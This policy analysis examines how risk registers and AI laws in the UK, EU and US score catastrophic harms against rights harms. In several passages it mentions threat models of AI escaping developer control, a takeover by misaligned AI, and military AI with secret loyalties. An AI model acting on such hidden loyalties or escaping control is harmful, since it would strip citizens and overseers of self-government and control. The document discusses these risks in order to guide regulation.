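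The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) gave the highest score for fatalities to any scenario with more than 1,000 deaths, so its top impact score covers an enormous range. The table applies that threshold to three invented risks, counting only deaths.

| Risk | Chance in five years | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Likelihood score | Impact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24% | 900 | 216 | 4 | 4 |
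| B | 6% | 1,100 | 66 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 0.1% | 60 million | 60,000 | 1 | 5 |

On the grid, B looks worse than A, although A has more than three times as many expected deaths. C would kill most of the country's population and has about 900 times as many expected deaths as B, but it has the same impact score and a much lower likelihood score. Adding a sixth impact level for the loss of most of the population, or of the state, would fix the worst of this problem.

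The different time periods also distort comparisons. A 15% chance scores 4 whether it covers two years, which is about 7.8% a year, or five years, which is only about 3.2% a year. Officials would have to decide which period to use for AI. The choice depends on whether the risk is malicious, and it is not obvious whether a misaligned system that nobody told to attack counts as malicious.

These faults matter less for the register's main purpose, which is planning for emergencies. Many emergencies have similar consequences, so stockpiles and trained responders are useful whatever the exact odds. The Cabinet Office calls the register a planning tool, not a prediction. The faults matter more when ministers use it to decide which dangers to spend money on preventing. For that decision, a cost-benefit analysis using the value of a statistical life would at least distinguish 1,100 deaths from 60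 million.

Planning for a single worst case for each risk can also leave a country prepared for the wrong disaster. Before COVID-19, British officials had based their pandemic scenario on influenza. In its first report, in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that they consider a wider range of scenarios for each risk. This applies at least as strongly to AI, since a plan for AI agents that attack computer networks would be little use against an AI system inside the army with secret loyalties.

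### An AI-assisted pandemic

The grid suits events like a pandemic, which has a beginning and causes deaths, hospital admissions and lost output that officials can estimate. In the 2023 register's scenario, half the population falls ill, about 1.34 million people need hospital treatment and up to 840,000 die. The 2026 scenario also assumes that up to half the population could have symptoms.

Suppose such a pandemic has a 10% chance of happening in the next five years, and AI raises that to 15% by helping someone design and release a pathogen. The likelihood score stays at 4, which covers 5% to 25%. Even if the designed pathogen would kill ten times as many people as a natural one, the impact score stays at 5, the maximum. If a natural pandemic would kill 840,000 people and the designed pathogen accounts for only the extra 5 percentage points, expected deaths rise sixfold, from 84,000 to 504,000,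 but the pandemic's position on the grid does not change.

The grid can therefore score an AI-assisted pandemic but can't show how much AI adds to the risk. Hospitals have little need for that information, since they need beds and protective equipment whether or not someone designed the disease. But it matters a great deal for prevention, because identity checks on people who order biological materials can stop an attacker but not a virus that passes from animals to humans.

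### A slow loss of democratic control

The 2026 register does include interference in the democratic process. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the register's examples are attacks on election systems, intimidation of candidates or voters, leaks of stolen information, a worsening online information space and foreign involvement in any of these. Officials can date most of these, and the manipulated election described earlier would fit this category fairly well.

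National risk assessments that look only two years ahead could miss gradual disempowerment. Suppose AI reduces voters' influence over their government by 3% a year. In any two-year period they lose about 6% of it, which officials might reasonably score as minor. After 30 years, voters would have only 40% of their original influence, even though officials could have accurately scored the loss as minor in all fifteen assessments.

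Another difficulty is that none of the seven impact scales measures self-government. A slow loss of control might cause no deaths, leave the water supply intact and make the economy grow. Even the bloodless takeover, which happens on a single day, might score highly only on security or public behaviour, and neither scale measures what people would have lost.

The *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), the Netherlands' national risk analysis by a network of research institutes and government bodies, scores damage to the democratic constitutional state as a separate criterion. This criterion covers harm to the state's institutions, to rights and freedoms, and to other core values in the constitution, so a scenario can receive a high score even if nobody dies. But the method relies on scenarios over a limited period, which makes it better suited to assessing a coup than a decline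 over 30 years.

A slow decline fits better in the Chronic Risks Analysis, which covers gradual erosion. Officials could use it to track a few measures over decades, such as the share of major public decisions that AI makes, and agree beforehand what level would require action. Otherwise each government could leave the problem to the next.

### Looking further ahead

A short time horizon makes existential risk look small even to people who take it seriously. Ord estimates a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in a century. Spread evenly, that comes to about 0.5% in five years, which gives a likelihood score of 2. Ord does not claim that the risk is spread evenly, and the score should be higher if most of the risk falls in the next few decades.

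The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025* covers risks only up to 2025 because the technology was changing so quickly. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) instead describes five possible futures. They range from slower progress than expected to rapid growth with widespread job losses and severe risks, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). Ministers can test a policy against all five without agreeing on how likely each one is.

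The United States chose a much longer horizon of 30 years. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of a defence law, required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess global catastrophic and existential risks over that period, including risks from emerging technologies. The Act defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It reserves "existential" for human extinction, so even a permanent dictatorship would count only as a global catastrophe.

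*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), from the American research organisation RAND, covers supervolcanoes, asteroid and comet impacts, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI. The researchers found that AI could destabilise governments, economies and critical infrastructure, might lead to human disempowerment, and could make the other dangers worse. They expected overall global catastrophic risk to increase over the next decade.

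RAND was far less certain about AI than about asteroids, because the danger from AI depends on how quickly the technology develops and how people choose to use it. Its work therefore supports preparing for several kinds of AI disaster more strongly than it supports giving AI any particular rank.

The Act also told FEMA to plan for meeting people's basic needs after a global catastrophe and to test the plan in an exercise. But RAND's assessment seems to have had little influence on later policy. It came out days before the 2024 presidential election, and in March 2025 President Trump ordered officials to develop a National Risk Register within 240 days. The order covers natural and malign risks to national infrastructure and its users, a narrower subject than the survival of civilisation. The Act requires a new assessment only every ten years, and RAND finished the first one almost two years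 before the Hugging Face intrusion.

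## Where AI laws draw the line between catastrophic and ordinary harm

Unlike the national risk assessments officials use to plan for emergencies, laws can impose duties on AI companies, so legislators have to decide which harms should trigger which duties. The EU classifies AI partly by how capable a model is and partly by what people use it for. Three American states set thresholds based on deaths and dollars of damage, while the United Kingdom has no official threshold. None of these jurisdictions has made existential catastrophe a legal category.

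### Two sets of duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate rules for the most capable models and for sensitive uses of AI. Systemic risk is its term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The definition in Article 3(65), which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, reprint, has three parts:

1. The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, meaning capabilities that at least match those of the most advanced models.
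2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. It can spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the developer to the companies that build products on the model and the people who use them.

This definition sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require the harm to be irreversible. It also covers harm to fundamental rights, so a model could pose a systemic risk even if it caused no deaths.

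The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations). The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact. The model's provider, usually its developer, must then evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

The high-risk rules depend on what a system is for, regardless of the size of the model behind it. The Act lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring, policing, border control and decisions about public benefits. These rules cover the biased lending software described earlier. Its developer must check the training data for bias and design the software so that people can oversee it. A bank must assess the software's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation.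 These duties protect each applicant, so they apply even if the harm doesn't spread at scale.

Systemic risk includes large-scale harm to rights as well as catastrophe, and the high-risk rules protect rights but also cover AI that helps run power grids and medical devices, where a fault could kill people.

### The dispute over the Code of Practice

The Act doesn't spell out how a provider should look for systemic risks. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide that the Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives companies one way to comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers that follow it must always assess four risks:

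- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- people losing control of a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Risks to rights go through an extra step before the full assessment. The provider lists the risks its model might pose, drawing on examples such as discrimination, loss of privacy and threats to free expression. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic. It adds only those to the four risks in the full assessment.

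Suppose a developer finds that its new model prefers male names when it ranks job applicants. If its older and weaker models do the same, the developer could argue that the bias isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and therefore isn't systemic. It could not avoid assessing the risk from chemical weapons this way, because the Code already classifies that risk as systemic.

An earlier draft gave rights even less protection. In March 2025, Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris objected in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* that the third draft made everything except the four risks optional. Discrimination had been on the compulsory list until then. The optional list also included child sexual abuse material and risks to democratic processes. But it also included major accidents and damage to critical infrastructure, so the draft did not simply put physical danger above rights.

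CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from rights groups and researchers, answers three arguments for the draft. One was that companies could comply easily because many already had safety frameworks covering similar risks. According to the letter, only one of the frameworks the drafters had cited meaningfully addressed human rights. This is a good reply, since a law meant to change companies' practices shouldn't copy the gaps in them.

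Another argument was that harm to rights mostly arises in finished products. The same model might be harmless in an email program and discriminatory in hiring software. This is often true, but some of the bias comes from the training data. Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors point out that the developer is often the only one able to inspect and clean that data, so the companies that build on a model can't fully solve the problem on their own.

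The remaining argument was legal. The drafters read the Act as covering only risks that come from high-impact capabilities, which would exclude discrimination because weaker models can discriminate too. The critics replied in their letter that a model's reach or its effects on rights can be enough. The wording of Article 3(65) favours the drafters, because it mentions reach and effects as reasons why an impact is significant, not as substitutes for the link to high-impact capabilities. But the critics have good evidence of what legislators wanted. Recital 110, an explanatory passage in the Act that Uuk and colleagues quote, lists harmful bias, discrimination and threats to privacy among the risks that need attention.

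Some of the politicians who negotiated the Act also protested, warning the Commission that voluntary tests could let AI providers with extreme political positions distort European elections (Fortune, 2025). Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, suggested that the political climate may have helped weaken the text.

The final Code was a compromise. Providers again have to look for risks to rights, but only the original four risks always count as systemic. Benifei and another leading member of Parliament, Michael McNamara, welcomed it as a "first level of protection", according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*.

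The order reflects the drafters' view of what is special about frontier AI more than a judgement about which harms are worst. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say that the legal definition centres on the link to frontier capabilities, and that they wrote the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies. The order still favours the four risks, because a company has a commercial reason to keep its list of systemic risks short and makes the first decision on whether to include risks to rights.

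### American thresholds in deaths and dollars

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives a number. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
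- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

California's SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents and protects employees who report dangers.

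New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally covered harms that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or cost at least $1 billion. Legislators later amended it to follow California's model, lowering the threshold to more than 50 people. Illinois's SB 315 takes a similar approach and adds independent audits.

Fifty deaths is far below an existential catastrophe, and even Grey and Segerie's threshold for a catastrophic risk, a tenth of the world's population, is about 16 million times higher. A low legal threshold still makes sense, because a model that can help someone kill 60 people might also help a more ambitious attacker kill thousands. The duties also depend on risk, so a company has to look for the danger before anyone dies. The weakness of these definitions is that they count injuries and property damage but not lost votes, lost privacy or unequal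 treatment, however many people suffer them.

### From two federal categories to one

The US federal government has no comparable law for frontier models, but it has rules for its own use of AI. In March 2024, the White House budget office told agencies to sort their most sensitive systems into two groups. "Safety-impacting" AI, such as a system that controls a dam, could endanger lives, the environment or critical infrastructure. "Rights-impacting" AI played a main part in decisions about people's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to public services, such as who receives disability payments.

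Agencies had to test and monitor both kinds. For rights-impacting AI, they also had to look for discrimination, consult affected groups, and tell people when the system had contributed to a decision against them.

In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced both groups with a single category, "high-impact" AI. It covers AI with significant effects on rights or safety, so the dam and the disability payments now fall under the same rules. Agencies must still test these systems, assess their effects, keep people in charge and offer appeals where appropriate. But the new memo dropped the specific instruction to find and reduce algorithmic discrimination.

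The change therefore removed the formal distinction between rights and safety without putting safety first, but it weakened one protection that mattered mainly for rights. Both memos dealt with particular uses of AI inside government and exempted national security systems, so neither was about catastrophe.

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments from private developers of the most advanced AI. In September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on superintelligence. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court.

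### A British institute without legal powers

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that Narayan, the AI minister, later said the new name reflected growing national security concerns.

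The new remit leaves out some important rights, but it doesn't separate catastrophes from ordinary harms. It covers fraud, which happens every day, and child sexual abuse, which gravely violates the child's rights. The listed risks are alike in that police, soldiers or intelligence agencies already deal with them.

The institute also has no legal power over AI companies and can test their models only if they agree. Narayan told MPs and peers in February 2026 that British regulators mostly wait until an AI system is released before checking whether it complies with the law. One exception he gave was the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which sets conditions that organisations must meet before they let software make certain decisions about people (Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026)). British law therefore gives people enforceable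 rights against discrimination and unfair automated decisions, while testing for catastrophic risks remains voluntary for companies.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the AI safety report mentioned earlier, *Guardrails for growth*, in November 2026. The first of the ten gaps it identifies is the lack of official definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds, which leaves developers to set their own. Society for Computers & Law reports that companies told the committee they would not release unsafe models, but that they use different thresholds and judge whether their own models meet them. The committee wants both a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and a framework of digital rights with remedies, and it warns that neither would be enough alone.

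Political attention can also shift faster than the law. In the same evidence session, Narayan welcomed a move in international discussions from abstract, long-term risks to harms people experience now, such as violence against women and girls. On 30 November Burnham told MPs what he wanted other governments to agree on, and LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* lists his four aims, which include AI that does what people want, prompt reports of incidents and independent checks on developers. None covers discrimination or a remedy for people harmed by AI. The summer's warnings and incidents, which came between the two statements, probably explain much of the change.

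### A denial of benefits and an attack that kills 60 people

The table shows how each law or policy would treat two hypothetical cases. In the first, a benefits agency's fraud-detection software wrongly stops payments to 30,000 families, who lose an average of $5,000 each. In the second, a small group uses a frontier model to help make a nerve agent and kills 60 people with it.

| Law or policy | Wrongful denial of benefits | Attack that kills 60 people |
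|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A high-risk use, with duties from December 2027 or later | A systemic risk that the model's provider must assess and reduce |
| California's SB 53 and similar state laws | Not a catastrophic risk | A catastrophic risk |
| US federal memo of 2025 | High-impact AI, if a federal agency uses it | Not covered, because the memo is about agencies' own use of AI |
| UK law | Equality, data protection and human rights law apply | Criminal law applies to the attackers, but no AI law required the developer to test the model |

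The families' total loss is $150 million, well below California's threshold. Even if the software had wronged 300,000 families and cost them $1.5 billion, the case would not qualify, because the software neither helped make a weapon, nor committed a crime on its own, nor escaped control. The software would probably also be too small to count as a frontier model.

American families still have some protection. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the state must normally offer people a hearing before it ends their welfare payments. A law on catastrophic risk has less reason to cover benefits if the constitution already does, although a hearing helps only the families who know to ask for one. The EU's high-risk duties are meant to catch the fault before any family loses money, but they may take effect late, since public authorities have until August 2030 to make some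 existing systems comply.

Whether an attack counts as catastrophic can depend on injuries and how the AI was used, as well as on the number of deaths. California's definition would also cover a nerve-agent attack that killed 45 people and seriously injured six. New York's original threshold would have excluded the nerve-agent attack that killed 60 unless it also seriously injured at least 40 others. If hackers killed 60 hospital patients by directing an AI system through each step of a cyberattack, California's definition would probably not apply, because it covers a cyberattack only if the AI acts without meaningful human oversight. The EU's Code has no such condition and covers both the nerve-agent attack and the cyberattack.

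SB 53 requires developers to plan for attacks like this one and report them, but the victims' relatives would still have to rely on ordinary negligence law for compensation. The families who lost their benefits might have an easier case, since the agency that wronged them made an identifiable decision about each family.

### A bloodless loss of self-government

Neither case resembles the bloodless takeover described earlier, in which a faction uses AI to seize power for good without killing anyone.

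The EU's rules come closest to covering catastrophic risks to core human values. As Samwald and colleagues set out, the EU's Code of Practice lists concentration of power and risks to democratic processes among the examples that providers should consider. Providers should also consider whether a harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse. A takeover by misaligned AI would be a loss of control, one of the four risks every provider must assess.

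The Code would help against people using obedient AI to seize power only if the provider had identified that risk. The four risks that every provider must consider don't include concentrated power or irreversible change, which are both among Uuk and colleagues' 13 categories of systemic risk. A developer that built secret loyalties into its own systems would also be the one deciding whether to examine that danger. The Act also exempts AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

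The EU's rules are also poorly suited to gradual disempowerment. Under the Code, each company assesses the risks from its own model. Hundreds of companies could each truthfully report that their model makes almost no difference to self-government while voters' influence disappeared. The high-risk rules cover AI designed to influence elections, but voters could lose influence gradually without anyone intending it.

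California's law would not cover the takeover, because the takeover causes no deaths, injuries or property damage, and the AI acts under the faction's direction. The federal memo protects people when an agency makes decisions about them, but it does not protect the system through which they choose a government. In the United Kingdom, as in most countries, seizing power is already a crime, but after a successful takeover the faction would control the police who enforce that law. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention mentions threats to democracy, but it is not yet in force and excludes national defence.

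Legislators could add a test to the ones for deaths and financial losses, such as a lasting loss of people's ability to replace their government. This would be harder to measure than a death toll, and companies might complain that they couldn't tell what the law required. But some assessment is possible, since Dutch analysts already score damage to democratic institutions in their national risk assessment. A law could start with narrower duties, such as an independent search for secret loyalties in any AI system an army buys.

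### What the European timetable reveals

Judging by the dates in the EU AI Act, legislators seem to have cared more about catastrophe than about rights. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. Most high-risk duties were due to begin the same month, but legislators postponed them shortly beforehand in a set of amendments known as the AI Omnibus.

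| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and benefits, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
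| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, originally due on 2 August 2027 |

The earliest rules, however, were bans, and most of them protect individual rights. Breaking them also carries the Act's highest fines, up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, compared with 3% for breaches of the rules on systemic risk. The amendments that delayed the high-risk duties also added the ban on sexual images. McNamara, who helped negotiate the amendments, said this would let authorities act against AI that compromises fundamental rights or human dignity, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

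There are other explanations for the delay. The technical standards that companies needed for high-risk AI were running late, and guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, due in February 2026, were still a draft on 19 May, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. By contrast, providers of general-purpose models had been able to use the Code of Practice since July 2025.

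The two sets of rules also differ greatly in scale. The Code's drafters expected systemic-risk duties to apply to at most 15 companies, which the Commission supervises directly. The high-risk rules apply to employers, banks, schools and public authorities in 27 countries, and depend largely on national regulators. Starting with the few large companies is therefore easier, whatever one's view of the risks.

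Economic policy probably mattered most. The same report on the deal quotes a negotiator saying that Europe needed to promote innovation, support start-ups and make AI easier to build. This puts economic growth, rather than the prevention of catastrophe, above rights protection. Legislators may also have thought a delay was tolerable because data protection and equality laws already applied to hiring and benefits, while little else required developers to test frontier models for weapons risks.

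These explanations don't entirely rule out a difference in priority. In July 2025, executives from more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause that would also cover the duties for general-purpose models, but legislators left those duties in place. The Code was more than two months late, yet the duties it explains took effect on time. Critics can fairly ask why European institutions finished the guidance for frontier models first. In Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, rights groups also accused the Commission of going far beyond the "technical changes" it had promised and of failing to follow basic democratic procedures.

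The reason for the delay makes little difference to a family that loses its benefits in early 2027, but it matters more for predicting what legislators will do next. If unfinished standards were the obstacle, the high-risk duties should begin on the new dates once the standards are ready. If legislators postpone the duties again after that, there must be another reason.
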